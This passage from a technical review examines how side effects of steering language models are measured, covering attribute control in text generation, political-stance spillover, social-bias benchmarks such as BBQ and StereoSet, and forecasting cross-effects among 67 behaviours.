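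However, this cannot explain scores well below zero. Gemma-4B averaged −0.33 for clarity in arguments, far outside the range that chance would normally produce over 75 prompts. The judge must have consistently rated the supposedly clearer arguments as less clear. The model may have added explanations to make its points clearer, while the judge rated short statements as clearer. The printed prompts do not define the attributes they name, so the model and the judge could have applied different but reasonable meanings of "clarity". Defining it in the judge's prompt might not be enough, because judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges.

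The human check is too small to settle this. Three people each saw six of the judge's rankings, one per attribute, and said whether they agreed, somewhat agreed or disagreed. Their agreement scored 14 out of 18 points, but only three of the opinions concerned clarity, and the paper does not report those separately. People may also accept a ranking they would not have produced themselves. All the texts came from single-attribute requests, so the check doesn't show whether the judge can rank humour when persuasiveness varies too.

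Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, used a more demanding check for an earlier single-attribute test. People chose between two texts, and their choices closely matched the ratings based on GPT-4's comparisons. But a judge that is reliable on one attribute may not be reliable on another. Among pairs of judges that disagreed about which answer was better overall, Cao and colleagues found 91.5% agreement on harmfulness but 64.2% on factual accuracy. To test GPT-4.1 on clarity, a researcher could give it five versions of an argument that a person had deliberately written at different levels of clarity.

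### What a ranking leaves out

Rank correlation does not detect overshoot. If a user asks for a little humour and gets a very funny text, ρ is still 1 as long as the texts for higher levels are even funnier. Adding persuasiveness could also make all five texts less funny without lowering ρ.

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of such errors. They used ten levels, from 0 to 9, and converted GPT-4's comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A text rated 100 points above another should win 64% of comparisons between them. The expected rating rises evenly with the level *c*:

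expected rating = minimum + (c / 9) × (maximum − minimum)

For example, on a scale from 1,000 to 1,900, level 3 should have a rating of 1,300. If a model's level-3 texts average 1,600, its error at that level is 300 points, even if it puts all ten levels in the right order.

Differences in the spacing between levels might also explain why Gemma loses its lead. Suppose two models both have a ρ of 1 when only humour is specified, but one model's levels of humour are 20 rating points apart and the other's are 200 apart. A second attribute that shifts each text's rating by up to 50 points can change the order of the first model's texts but not the second's. Nobody has checked whether Gemma's levels are closer together than Qwen's, but Elo ratings could show this.

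Labroo and colleagues also score the two attributes separately, so their results do not show how often both are right in the same text. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) measures this in tests that combine a sentiment with a topic. If each attribute is right in 80% of texts, both could be right in anywhere from 60% to 80%. A user who wants both will care most about this joint figure. It is less useful for detecting interference, because two attributes that are each right 80% of the time would both be right only 64% of the time even if they did not affect each other.

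### Are humour and persuasiveness independent?

Humour can win an audience over or distract it from the argument, and scholars still debate whether it helps or undermines persuasion, as Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018) note in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, a meta-analysis of 89 studies. If humour does affect persuasion, some of the interference between the two attributes may come from the attributes themselves rather than from a weakness in the models.

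Labroo and colleagues reply that their test only requires users to be able to tell the attributes apart and ask for a level of each, even if the attributes are not independent inside a model. A good method of control, they argue, should then follow both requests. This is a fair account of what users want, but it does not show that every request is feasible. For example, a persuasiveness of 0 makes sense for a story but not for an argument, which is by nature an attempt to persuade.

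The reply also weakens the paper's interpretation of its results. The abstract calls the losses surprising because the attributes should be separable, and describes them as a "fundamental limitation" of simple prompting. If humour and persuasiveness are linked, the losses are less surprising. The largest model tested has only 14 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

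Qwen's results are better evidence that the models are at least partly responsible for the drop in scores. Its score for humour in stories fell by only 0.04 when a random level of persuasiveness was also specified, while Gemma's fell by 0.21 and Llama's by 0.48. If humour and persuasiveness were impossible to combine, Qwen's score should have fallen much more.

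## Steering a stance or a social bias

A program can score formality by counting nouns and pronouns, but no formula can calculate a *stance*, the position a text takes on a disputed question, because the same words can express different positions on different topics. The sentence "The government should stay out of this" supports abortion rights in a text about abortion and opposes gun control in a text about guns. Most Americans would call the first position left-wing and the second right-wing. Researchers therefore measure stance with a judge model or multiple-choice questions, and errors in either can look like side effects of steering.

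For example, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning, with no label for a balanced answer. Suppose that steering a left-leaning model on abortion makes its answers about immigration more cautious, so that they no longer take a side. GPT-4o-mini still has to label each one left-leaning or right-leaning. If it labels half of them right-leaning, the model appears to have moved far to the right when it has only stopped taking sides.

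Multiple-choice questions need no judge but have a similar problem. A model that answers a two-option question at random picks each option half the time. If a model normally chooses the anti-immigration option 25% of the time, steering that only made its answers more random would raise that figure toward 50%, which would look like a shift against immigration.

The wording of the question matters too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares answers to the same policy question with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Other versions first mention either pressure on public services or economic growth. The paper cautions that in these versions a model may be discussing the premise it was given as well as changing its position. One prompt per issue is also too few. *IssueBench* (2025) uses many writing requests per issue and records what share of the responses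 takes each stance. It found that the stronger a model's usual stance, the harder it was to steer the model away from that stance.

Even with perfect measurement, people can disagree about which shifts are unintended, because positions on different issues tend to go together. Americans who oppose abortion, for example, are more likely than others to want less immigration. But the first position doesn't require the second, and the US Catholic bishops oppose abortion while defending immigrants. A shift on immigration is therefore a side effect if a developer asks a model to argue against abortion, but it is arguably part of the request if the developer asks the model to write as a typical conservative commentator.

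### One axis for each issue

Chang and colleagues' goal-space for rewriting could be adapted to stance by giving each issue an axis from −1 to 1, where the sign shows the side. Tone, length and factual accuracy would each have an axis from 0 to 1. Tone matters because style and stance can interact. For example, instructing Qwen3-8B to be engaging made its answers seem less impartial. An essay about abortion usually says nothing about immigration, so the evaluator has to ask the model about immigration separately. In the rewriting test a point describes a single text, but here it would describe a model's answers to a set of questions.

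The numbers in this example are invented. Positive values mean a restrictive position on abortion or immigration, and a higher tone score means more heated language.

| | Abortion | Immigration | Tone | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Goal | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After steering | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.346. Miscalibration is only 0.2, because the model made four fifths of the requested change on abortion, but orthogonality is 0.638, mostly because its stance on immigration also moved. A single left–right score that averages the two issues would hide both errors. It would rise from −0.05 to 0.3 against a goal of 0.2, which looks like an overshoot even though the model undershot on abortion.

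If the user had also wanted immigration at 0.2, the steering error would be 0.173, half as large. Whether the user wants the two positions to shift together therefore affects the score more than the changes in tone and accuracy combined.

The formula counts any unrequested change as an error, so a rise in accuracy from 0.9 to 1.0 would be penalized as much as a fall to 0.8. An evaluator would do better to report accuracy separately and count only losses.

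### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested many untargeted positions and biases at once. A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations that is active when the model reads about a particular topic. The researchers found features with dictionary learning, then added a constant in a feature's direction while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. Unlike the activation steering described earlier, this method does not need pairs of contrasting prompts.

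The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, out of millions. Most concerned social bias or politics, such as age stereotypes, opposition to abortion, and political neutrality. They varied the steering strength, called the steering factor, from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had relatively little effect on accuracy in two knowledge tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, and this range was much the same for all 29 features. Outside it, accuracy fell sharply. In one example, they asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while they steered a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At a factor of 5, the model completed it with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, which is outside the range, it talked about elementary school teachers instead.

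Side effects also appeared inside the safe range. Raising the "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Raising "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%.

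A feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active. The researchers note that this may not match what the feature does when someone turns it up, which helps explain the last result. It also means a developer can't predict side effects by reading the labels.

Some of the rise in anti-immigration answers could come from more erratic answering. A political neutrality feature raised them by 24 points, more than the pro-life feature did, although the pro-life feature had the largest effect according to a caption in the post. The neutrality feature also raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers read as neutrality on the issue, but random answers would also produce 50%. The post gives no results for random directions of the same strength, which would help to distinguish neutrality from random answering.

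### Prompts had side effects too

Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, repeated the test with written instructions instead of features. Each instruction gave the model a view on abortion, and the researchers then asked it about both abortion and immigration.

| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
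| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

Between the two "generally" prompts, anti-abortion answers rose by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35, so the off-target change was half the intended one. The ratio was 43% for the pro-life feature and only 14% between the two "strongly" prompts, so the comparison depends on which prompts are used. Anthropic's conclusion that neither method is clearly more precise seems fair.

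The first row doesn't fit the idea of a left–right package, in which the strongest support for abortion rights should go with the fewest anti-immigration answers. That prompt tells the model to emphasise women's bodily autonomy, which has little bearing on immigration, so the model may have answered some of the immigration questions almost at random. The table has no row for the model without a prompt, so we can't tell from it how far each prompt moved the model from its usual answers.

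### A lower bias score can mean fewer answers

In Anthropic's most encouraging result, two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. But a BBQ score can fall even if the model's preferences don't change.

BBQ questions come in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer. It might mention an old and a young person and ask which of them is bad with computers, and the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that settles the question. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the score for ambiguous questions is a product:

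ambiguous score = share of questions answered × bias among those answers

Here "answered" means that the model named a person or group. The bias among those answers is twice the share that fit the stereotype, minus 1. A model that always chooses "unknown" scores 0, whichever person or group it would have picked if it had to name one.

One study steered Qwen2.5-7B away from stereotypes with a direction taken from contrasting answers, and tested it on 28,824 questions. On ambiguous questions, the bias score fell in all 11 categories. On questions where the text contained the answer, it fell in eight categories, stayed the same in one, and rose for age and religion.

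For religion, the bias score on ambiguous questions hardly changed, going from 0.075 to 0.072. But the share of questions the model answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, so the bias among its answers must have risen from 0.089 to 0.148. In a separate test on six categories, the model wrongly switched to "unknown" on 20.8% of the questions that the text did answer.

The effect varies by model, so an evaluator has to check each one. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of steering barely changed how often the model answered in five of six categories, and it lowered the bias score in all six when the text contained the answer. Across 99 combinations of model and settings, answering less often accounted for more than half of the change in only 17%.

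Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's study. Its neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ, which would happen if the model chose "unknown" even when the text gave the answer. The multiple-perspectives feature did not lower accuracy, so its effect is harder to explain this way. The published results don't include the share of "unknown" answers, which would show whether the model was choosing "unknown" more often.

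### Stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated answers

A test with a third, unrelated option can show what a steered model chooses instead of the stereotype. *StereoSet* (2020) offers a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated option. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) prints an example with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". If a steered model chooses "soft" less often, it may be choosing "determined" more often, as intended, or "fish".

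Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared how steering affects stereotyped and unrelated outputs in two kinds of model. *Pretrained* models have only learned to continue text, while *fine-tuned* models have had further training, for instance to follow instructions. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. An aggregate score hid this difference.

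The combined score usually reported for StereoSet shows how this can happen. *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models* (2023) gives it as

combined score = m × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

where m is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and s is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. A perfect model scores 100.

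The table applies this formula to two cases. The first uses invented numbers for a model in which steering removes unrelated answers. The second is from *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which altered the internal representations of the model Zephyr-7B. The combined scores are approximate because they use the model's first choices instead of StereoSet's separate comparisons.

| Case | Stereotype | Anti-stereotype | Unrelated | Combined score |
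|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, before | 50% | 35% | 15% | 70 |
| Invented, after | 57% | 40% | 3% | 80 |
| Zephyr-7B, before | 52.7% | 35.8% | 11.5% | 71.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 45.6% | 37.6% | 16.8% | 75.2 |

In the invented case, the score improves by ten points even though the model chooses the stereotype more often. Zephyr-7B chose the stereotype less often, but in about three quarters of the cases where it stopped doing so, it chose an unrelated answer instead, and its combined score still rose. Reporting all three percentages makes both problems obvious.

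Raedler and colleagues call the loss of unrelated outputs undesired. If "unrelated" means what it does in StereoSet, fewer such answers would be good in themselves, and the failure is that the steering missed its target. They hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations more *anisotropic*, or concentrated in a few directions. A direction meant for stereotypes would then overlap with directions for other behaviour.

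Li and colleagues did not see the same pattern when they tested four instruction-tuned models on StereoSet. Steering changed the preference for meaningful over unrelated options by at most 1.6 percentage points. Their measurements on BBQ suggest another explanation for poor targeting. The steering direction was almost at right angles to the direction that most affected the choice between stereotype and anti-stereotype, with a cosine of −0.016, so it would work badly even if fine-tuning had not crowded the activations together.

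### Training on one political topic

The clearest evidence that positions spread between issues comes from training. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One version learned from right-leaning answers, one from left-leaning answers and one from balanced answers, all in dry academic prose. The researchers then asked about other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, and a judge model scored the political lean of each answer. For each question, the side effect is

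shift = average lean after training − average lean before training

where negative values mean a move to the right. Averaged over the topics outside economics, the shift was −0.19 after right-leaning training and +0.17 after left-leaning training. On neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, the answers barely moved.

Training in both directions helps distinguish a political shift from a general effect of training. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), two versions of a Qwen model trained to support different sports teams both changed their political answers, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to the left or right. Comparing only one version with the original could have wrongly suggested a political shift. The opposite shifts in GPT-4.1 are much harder to explain as a general effect of training.

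The judge is also unlikely to be the main cause, because Graham and colleagues found the same pattern with forced-choice questions that a program scored by matching letters. The right-trained models even favored turning right over left at a fork in the road, which is not a political choice. Their balanced version of the model also ended up to the right of the original, so the original is not necessarily the best baseline.

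Prompting with the same material had smaller side effects than training. When the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, its answers on economics shifted almost as far as the trained model's, but its answers on other topics shifted much less.

A developer could cause this without meaning to change any political position. Training on 62 practical business questions whose answers leaned to one side produced about three quarters of the shift. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data reduced the spillover but did not remove it. With this mix, all ten topics still showed a significant shift after left-leaning training, compared with two after right-leaning training.

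The trained models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, but these scores provide little evidence about whether their political answers were accurate. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3-12B, with average shifts of −0.04 and +0.09.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent such spillover. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on right-leaning answers about one of six topics and measured how far its stance moved on the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. The root-mean-square shift averaged 0.63. They then repeated the training while freezing neurons that had responded to political training on every topic, and the average fell to 0.42. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. The paper describes the improvement as about 20%, which matches the drop of 0.21 on the scale, but the shift fell by a third relative to the original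 0.63.

The sizes of these shifts are doubtful, however. The judge had only two labels, and the prompt, as printed, asked the model to write from "a leaning perspective", which discourages balanced answers. The topics also overlap. Crime, the topic with the largest measured spillover, includes a training question about whether the justice system treats Black people fairly, so a model trained on that question also learns a position on race.

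Spillover can also start with what users say about themselves. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had users state their views on abortion and later ask about gun control. Only the answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, varied with those views. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), its answers to strongly pro-life users averaged 3.08, compared with 4.5 to 5.3 for all other groups. Grok refused 85% of the abortion questions from these strongly pro-life users, so an audit limited to abortion would have had few answers to score.

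## Steering internal activations and watching 67 behaviours

The studies of political stance looked for spillover on a few topics chosen in advance. Ong and colleagues searched more widely. They steered one behaviour at a time in three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and scored 67 behaviours in every answer. Between a third and a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a side effect. They could also forecast, better than chance, whether steering would raise or lower another behaviour, but were worse at forecasting the size of the change.

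### How the measurement works

The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, using analogies and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, the researchers derived a steering direction from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They kept a direction only if it reliably changed its own behaviour as intended. On the three models, 52, 52 and 47 directions passed. The researchers still measured the behaviours whose directions failed.

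A behaviour can only change if the conversation gives it a chance to appear, so the researchers used six sets of 16 prompts, including vague requests ("Book me a flight."), broken code, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions.

They then looked for the widest range of strengths that left the text intact. An answer failed if it was too repetitive, or if its perplexity (how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model) rose by more than 20%. Negative strengths suppress a behaviour and positive ones amplify it. On Gemma-3-4B, the most common range was −0.02 to 0.02. The model answered every prompt four times at each of five evenly spaced strengths within each range, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.

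For each prompt and each behaviour, the researchers fitted a straight line through the 20 scores. Its slope is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where α is the strength, ᾱ is the average strength, s is the judge's score and Σ means adding up over the 20 answers. Suppose the average scores for one prompt are as follows.

| Strength | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

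Since every strength has four answers, the averages give the same slope as the 20 separate scores. The top of the fraction is −0.040 − 0.021 + 0 + 0.022 + 0.044 = 0.005, and the bottom is 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.001, so the slope is 5. Multiplying the slope by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a shift of 0.20 points from one end to the other.

Each cell of the *cross-effect table* is the average slope over all 96 prompts, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Unlike the win rates for style words, these values measure how far a score moved.

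To separate real effects from noise, the researchers divided each average slope by its standard error, which depends on how much the slope varies between prompts. They tested 3,432 pairs on each Gemma model. If steering had no side effects, a 5% significance threshold would still flag about 172 of those pairs by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the pairs it flags.

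### Many side effects, most of them small

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of these side effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of them above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The shifts in the table are measured from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. A developer normally starts from the unsteered model, in the middle of that range, and would see only about half the shift. For the median side effect, half the shift is 0.10 to 0.13 points on a four-point scale, which a reader might well not notice.

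Some side effects were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. The number of side effects also varied widely. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours on that model, while steering detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

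Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects probably do not come from just any disturbance to the activations. However, this control covered only six cells, which is weak evidence for a table with thousands of cells.

The scores are a bigger worry. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers it rescored almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But one of the researchers also rated answers for 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model, and the resulting rankings matched the judge's well enough to pass a preset threshold for only four behaviours. The table is therefore a better guide to what judge models detect than to what people would notice.

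### Elaborate against terse

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the table on all three models. Each steering direction gets one number for how strongly it pushes towards elaborate answers, and each behaviour gets one for how much it rises when answers become more elaborate. The product of the two numbers is the estimate for each cell. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end of the pattern, and punchy copy and minimal answers are at the other. When the word "concise" makes a chatbot seem less expert, that is the same kind of effect.

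The researchers estimated that answer length could explain at most 19% of the variance in the table, based on each direction's effect on length and each behaviour's sensitivity to it. The pattern also remained when they adjusted the scores for length. The 67 scoring rubrics don't all measure the same thing either, since the leading pattern in unsteered answers accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance.

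The directions that pushed hardest towards elaboration still lengthened answers most, with a correlation of at least 0.93. The adjustment for length may also have been incomplete, because it relied on how scores vary with length in unsteered text. If the judge is biased towards authoritative-sounding elaboration, as Xu and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini to be, the adjustment would remove only the part of that bias that varies with length.

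A developer who watched only for elaboration would miss some side effects. For 43% to 50% of the significant pairs, most of the effect came from something other than the elaboration pattern. On the Gemma models, this was especially true of safety behaviours such as refusal.

### Side effects that reverse

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A plausible reason is that a thorough answer has room for doubts, while a model that starts by disclosing uncertainty may end its answer there.

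Such reversals, in which the two effects had opposite signs, occurred in 39, 95 and 53 pairs on the three models, or 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other. Almost all held up when the researchers randomly split the prompts in half and checked each half separately.

Reversals are a problem for the usual way of predicting side effects, which is to compare steering directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity. For directions scaled to length one, it is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products:

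cos(A, B) = v_A · v_B = v_B · v_A = cos(B, A)

The score is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. If the true effects have opposite signs, one prediction must be wrong. This is true of any symmetric score.

The best similarity score that Ong and colleagues tried explained only 23% of the variance for behaviours left out of the fit, and plain cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19%. Asymmetry is only part of the reason, because a perfect symmetric score could still explain about 60%, by a rough calculation from figures in the paper's appendix. Similarity between directions must therefore also be a poor predictor of the symmetric part of the effects.

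Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a safety check. Steering directions more similar to it did not have a more positive effect on refusal, so low similarity does not guarantee that steering will leave refusals unchanged.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested the role of similarity more directly by removing the overlap between two directions:

v_A′ = v_A − (v_A · v_B / ‖v_B‖²) v_B

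The new direction is at right angles to v_B, but steering with it could still produce behaviour B, at rates of up to 80%. This could happen because later layers transform the added direction, so two directions at right angles in one layer can overlap in the next.

A smaller experiment in *PERSONA* (2026) seems to favour similarity. Steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, by 18% of the effect on nervousness, which is consistent with the positive correlation between the two traits (0.601). But this was one pair of traits, and the experiment steered only nervousness, so it could not have detected a reversal.

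### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that can differ in the two directions. It needs only the steering direction and 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers.

From these answers the researchers learned two things. One is a *propagation map*, W, which estimates the activations four or five layers after the steered layer from the activations at that layer. The other is a *probe* for each behaviour, r, which predicts the judge's score from the later activations. The forecast sends the steering direction through the map and checks how far it points along the probe:

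predicted effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

A toy example shows how the signs can differ. Suppose activations consist of two numbers and W leaves them unchanged. Let v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Steering A raises B, because v_A · r_B = 0.5, but steering B lowers A, because v_B · r_A = −0.5. The cosine similarity between v_A and v_B is zero, which would suggest no side effect either way.

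The researchers tested the forecast by leaving out one steered behaviour at a time and comparing the predicted ranking of its side effects with the measured ranking. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The corrected cosine similarity accounts for steering directions all pointing broadly the same way.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
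| Cosine similarity, corrected | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without the propagation map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the most similar direction already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Highest possible score, given measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full forecast beat the other methods that use no steered answers, but it scored far below the maximum. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognise well, and with all 67 the forecast's scores fell to 0.221, 0.299 and 0.267. Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations, the scores hardly improved on two of the three models.

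The paper's headline result is that, among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted side effects, the forecast was right about whether the behaviour would rise or fall in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58% of cases.

However, plain cosine similarity did nearly as well. It was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the differences could be due to chance. The abstract's claim of "substantially higher accuracy than simple baselines" holds against constant guessing but not against cosine similarity. The forecast's firmer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and works for behaviours without a usable steering direction, which cosine similarity cannot handle.

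The forecast is weaker at predicting how much each behaviour will move. That depends mostly on the behaviour itself, so a fixed list of the behaviours that usually move most did better. Of the first five behaviours on that list, 42% to 54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% to 34% of the first five in the forecast. But making the list requires the measured table, which a developer with a new model would not have. The forecast is most useful for choosing which behaviours to test first.

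*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses similar reasoning to predict the side effects of steering features like those Anthropic steered. It treats the side effect on another feature as proportional to the overlap between the added direction and the directions to which that feature is sensitive. The paper presents this relationship as motivation rather than an exact description, since the relationship holds only for small changes.

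### What the slope shows about dose

An experiment that tests only one steering strength, such as Cho and colleagues' experiment on chatbots, can't show whether weaker steering would have been better. With five strengths, an evaluator can see how the intended change and the side effect each grow as the steering gets stronger.

If the intended change and the side effect both grow in proportion to steering strength, lowering the strength doesn't reduce the side effect per point of intended change. For example, if full strength raises the target by 1 point and another behaviour by 0.3, half strength raises them by 0.5 and 0.15, which is the same ratio. But if the side effect grows with the square of the strength, half strength raises them by 0.5 and 0.075, which halves the ratio.

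Some side effects do seem to grow this way. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model and tested their predictions on eleven real ones. The target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. The model's error in predicting the next word, by contrast, formed a U around zero:

increase in error ≈ c α²

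where c is never negative. Small doses therefore cost little in general quality, and the cost grows faster than the strength.

Measuring the effect of steering at only one strength can reverse a comparison. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) divided the effect of steering a model acting as a tool-using agent by the effect of steering it in ordinary chat. On one test with OLMo-2-7B, this ratio ranged from 3.877 to 0.590 depending on the strength, so steering looked far stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others. The ratio crossed 1 in all five cases he could score. He recommends comparing the strengths at which steering reaches half its full effect, which for Llama-3.1-8B were 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent. Pinto measured intended effects, but measuring side effects at a single strength could mislead in the same way.

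### What a straight line misses

A slope measures only the overall rise or fall. Suppose the average scores at the five strengths are 2.6, 2.2, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6. The strongest steering in either direction raises the score by 0.6 points, but the slope is exactly zero, so the table would show no side effect. Quality loss could easily follow this U shape, because the error in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis also rises on both sides of zero. The perplexity limit excludes the worst damage from the table, but smaller losses can still cancel out.

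Ong and colleagues checked for curvature, but only in pairs that already had a significant slope. A straight line was a significantly poor fit for 12% to 23% of the prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance, and allowing a curve improved the fit only modestly. The check would have excluded most behaviours that rose at both ends or fell at both ends, because they would not have had a significant slope.

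Some behaviours change direction as steering strength increases. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering a model to use tools more eagerly worsened its performance at intermediate strengths, while high strengths produced a different but stable kind of output. A straight line fitted to such results would describe neither range of strengths well.

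Averaging over prompts also hides changes that cancel out. If steering raises a behaviour on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest, the average slope can be zero. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which introduced a fitted slope as a score for steering, warned that summaries lose this detail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the share of samples that move the wrong way alongside the slope, and the cross-effect table could include the same figure.

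The table is fairly reliable about whether steering A tends to change B, but not about whether it does so in a particular setting, such as coding help or replies to upset customers. On Gemma-3-4B, the researchers removed each pair's average effect and compared what was left for each set of prompts between two halves of the data. The correlation was only 0.28, so showing where each side effect occurs would take more data.

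### A change of topic that four metrics missed

The table also has only 67 columns, and none of them measures the topic of the answer. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, where they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to change a verb's tense (past, present or future) or its aspect (the difference between "she drives" and "she is driving").

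The four main metrics were the share of outputs with the requested property, the share that were broken or repetitive, the share that had the property and were not broken, and *selectivity*, which also requires the other verb property to stay the same. When the models wrote a random sentence, 94% of Llama's outputs and 96% of Qwen's had the requested tense and were not broken.

But the content often changed too. One unsteered sentence began "The new policy will require all employees to undergo a background check". Steered towards the present tense, Llama wrote "I am a 25-year-old woman who is a student". The tense is right and the aspect is still simple, so this would count as a success on all four metrics. In another task, the model had to repeat "He has thought about this". Steered towards the past, it added a negation and wrote "He had not thought about anything else".

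To track these shifts, Klerings and colleagues also compared steered and unsteered outputs using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The average score was 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 for repeated sentences and 0.77 when the task was to change a sentence's tense or aspect, so the drift was greatest where the prompt constrained the content least. Changing the verb also lowers the score a little, so these scores don't reflect only changes of topic.

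Selectivity averaged below 50%, although the directions for tense and aspect were almost at right angles. The researchers conclude that steering one property often changes the other, which fits the poor record of similarity scores. However, selectivity is a share of all outputs, including those where steering failed. In the hardest case, only 18% of outputs gained the requested aspect, so selectivity could not have exceeded 18% even without side effects.

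In a handful of sentences that the researchers examined by hand, steering worked best just before the verb, while late or prolonged steering could change the topic or break the sentence. Ong and colleagues steered at every word of the prompt and the answer, so briefer steering might have caused fewer side effects than their table shows.

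## How counting side effects changes which steering method comes out ahead

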